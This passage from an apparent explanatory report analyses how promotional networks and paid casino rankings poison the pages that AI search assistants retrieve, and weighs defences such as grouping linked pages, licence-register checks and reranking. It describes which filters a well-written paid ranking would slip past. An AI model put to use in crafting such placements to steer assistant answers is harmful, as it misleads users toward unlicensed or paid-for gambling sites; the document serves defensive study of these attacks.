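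Suppose an assistant reads ten pages about fast payouts. Six rank Marlow Spins first, and four prefer a licensed casino. If five of the six come from linked accounts, they count as one source, and Marlow Spins trails by four sources to two.

Tang and colleagues found a case in which this would have mattered. Baidu's assistant Wenxin described the "one king and four queens" ranking of bicycle makers in two of three answers. One of those answers cited two pages on different sites that shared a passage of 2,630 characters. A reader would have seen two sources in agreement. Both pages supported the answer, so a check for that support would have passed it too.

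Merging similar titles wouldn't be enough to filter out promotional sources, because only 14 percent of the placements compared had a near-identical title on another account. Identifying the rest requires evidence about the accounts, such as promotion for several unrelated clients or bursts of posts about one client on the same day. These habits may be a more reliable signal than wording, because after the television broadcast the network used fewer rankings, but accounts kept publishing for the same clients together.

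Companies that run publishing platforms have the most information for identifying promotional accounts. Baidu owns both the chatbot Wenxin and the publishing platform Baijiahao, so it could look up an account's full history, whereas a company such as OpenAI usually sees only the pages it retrieves. Baidu could start with the accounts that publish the most placements, since 116 accounts, mostly on Baijiahao, published 27.5 percent of the total.

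Nobody has tested how much the proposal would improve answers. Tang and colleagues' rule for finding network accounts did not reliably exclude ordinary ones, so a provider that banned every account it matched could ban innocent writers. Counting linked pages as one source is safer because an honest page grouped by mistake would still have some weight.

A provider that compares pages without checking for links could make the problem worse. Martinez describes GRADA, a method that reranks pages by their relationships to each other and reduces the success of some attacks by up to about 80 percent. If such a method favors pages that resemble the rest of the results, fifty copies of the same product ranking would raise each other's positions.

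The proposal has a bigger gap for gambling, where ten unrelated affiliates can recommend the same casino because it pays them all. They would still count as ten sources because they do not share accounts or copy titles. An assistant could group pages whose tracking links lead to the same casino, but this would miss pages without such links.

### An accurate casino ranking with no label

The hardest test for these filters would be a well-written ranking of "fast payout casinos" on an old, reputable website. It would have no tracking links and get every payout time right, but it would put Marlow Spins first without disclosing that Marlow Spins paid for the ranking.

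A blocklist would miss a new promotional page until someone reported the site, and the publisher could then buy another site. A perplexity filter would let the page through. A language-model judge might flag it, but a calm, authoritative style gives it a good chance of passing. GEO Defender might rank it lower if it resembled the rewritten pages used in training, though nobody has tested this on pages written as advertising from the start. Counting a group of linked pages as one source would help only if the publisher had posted copies of the page.

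Marlow Spins isn't in the Gambling Commission's register, so the licence check would stop the assistant from recommending it to the woman in Leeds, however good the page was.

If the publisher sold first place to a licensed casino instead, the casino would pass the licence check, and none of the other filters could reliably detect that the order was for sale. The assistant could limit the damage by listing licensed casinos alphabetically instead of repeating the publisher's order, and by giving payout times it had checked on the casinos' own terms pages. Casinos then couldn't pay for a higher position, though the answer would be duller than a top ten.

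### What providers say they deploy

Google says it detects spam policy violations with automated systems and, where needed, human review. It may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into AI answers in Google Search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. It also finished rolling out a spam update in June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*. The policy doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't compare Google's filters with the experimental ones.

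In their replies to Investigate Europe, Microsoft cited its safety systems and OpenAI cited trained refusals. Both measures mainly concern what the user asks and what the assistant may answer. Neither company mentioned checking casinos against a licence register, which a provider could do with existing technology.

In Podqi's shopping test of three assistants, ChatGPT warned users about bad sites most often, but Landymore reports that it did so in only 24 percent of the answers in which it showed a risky shop.
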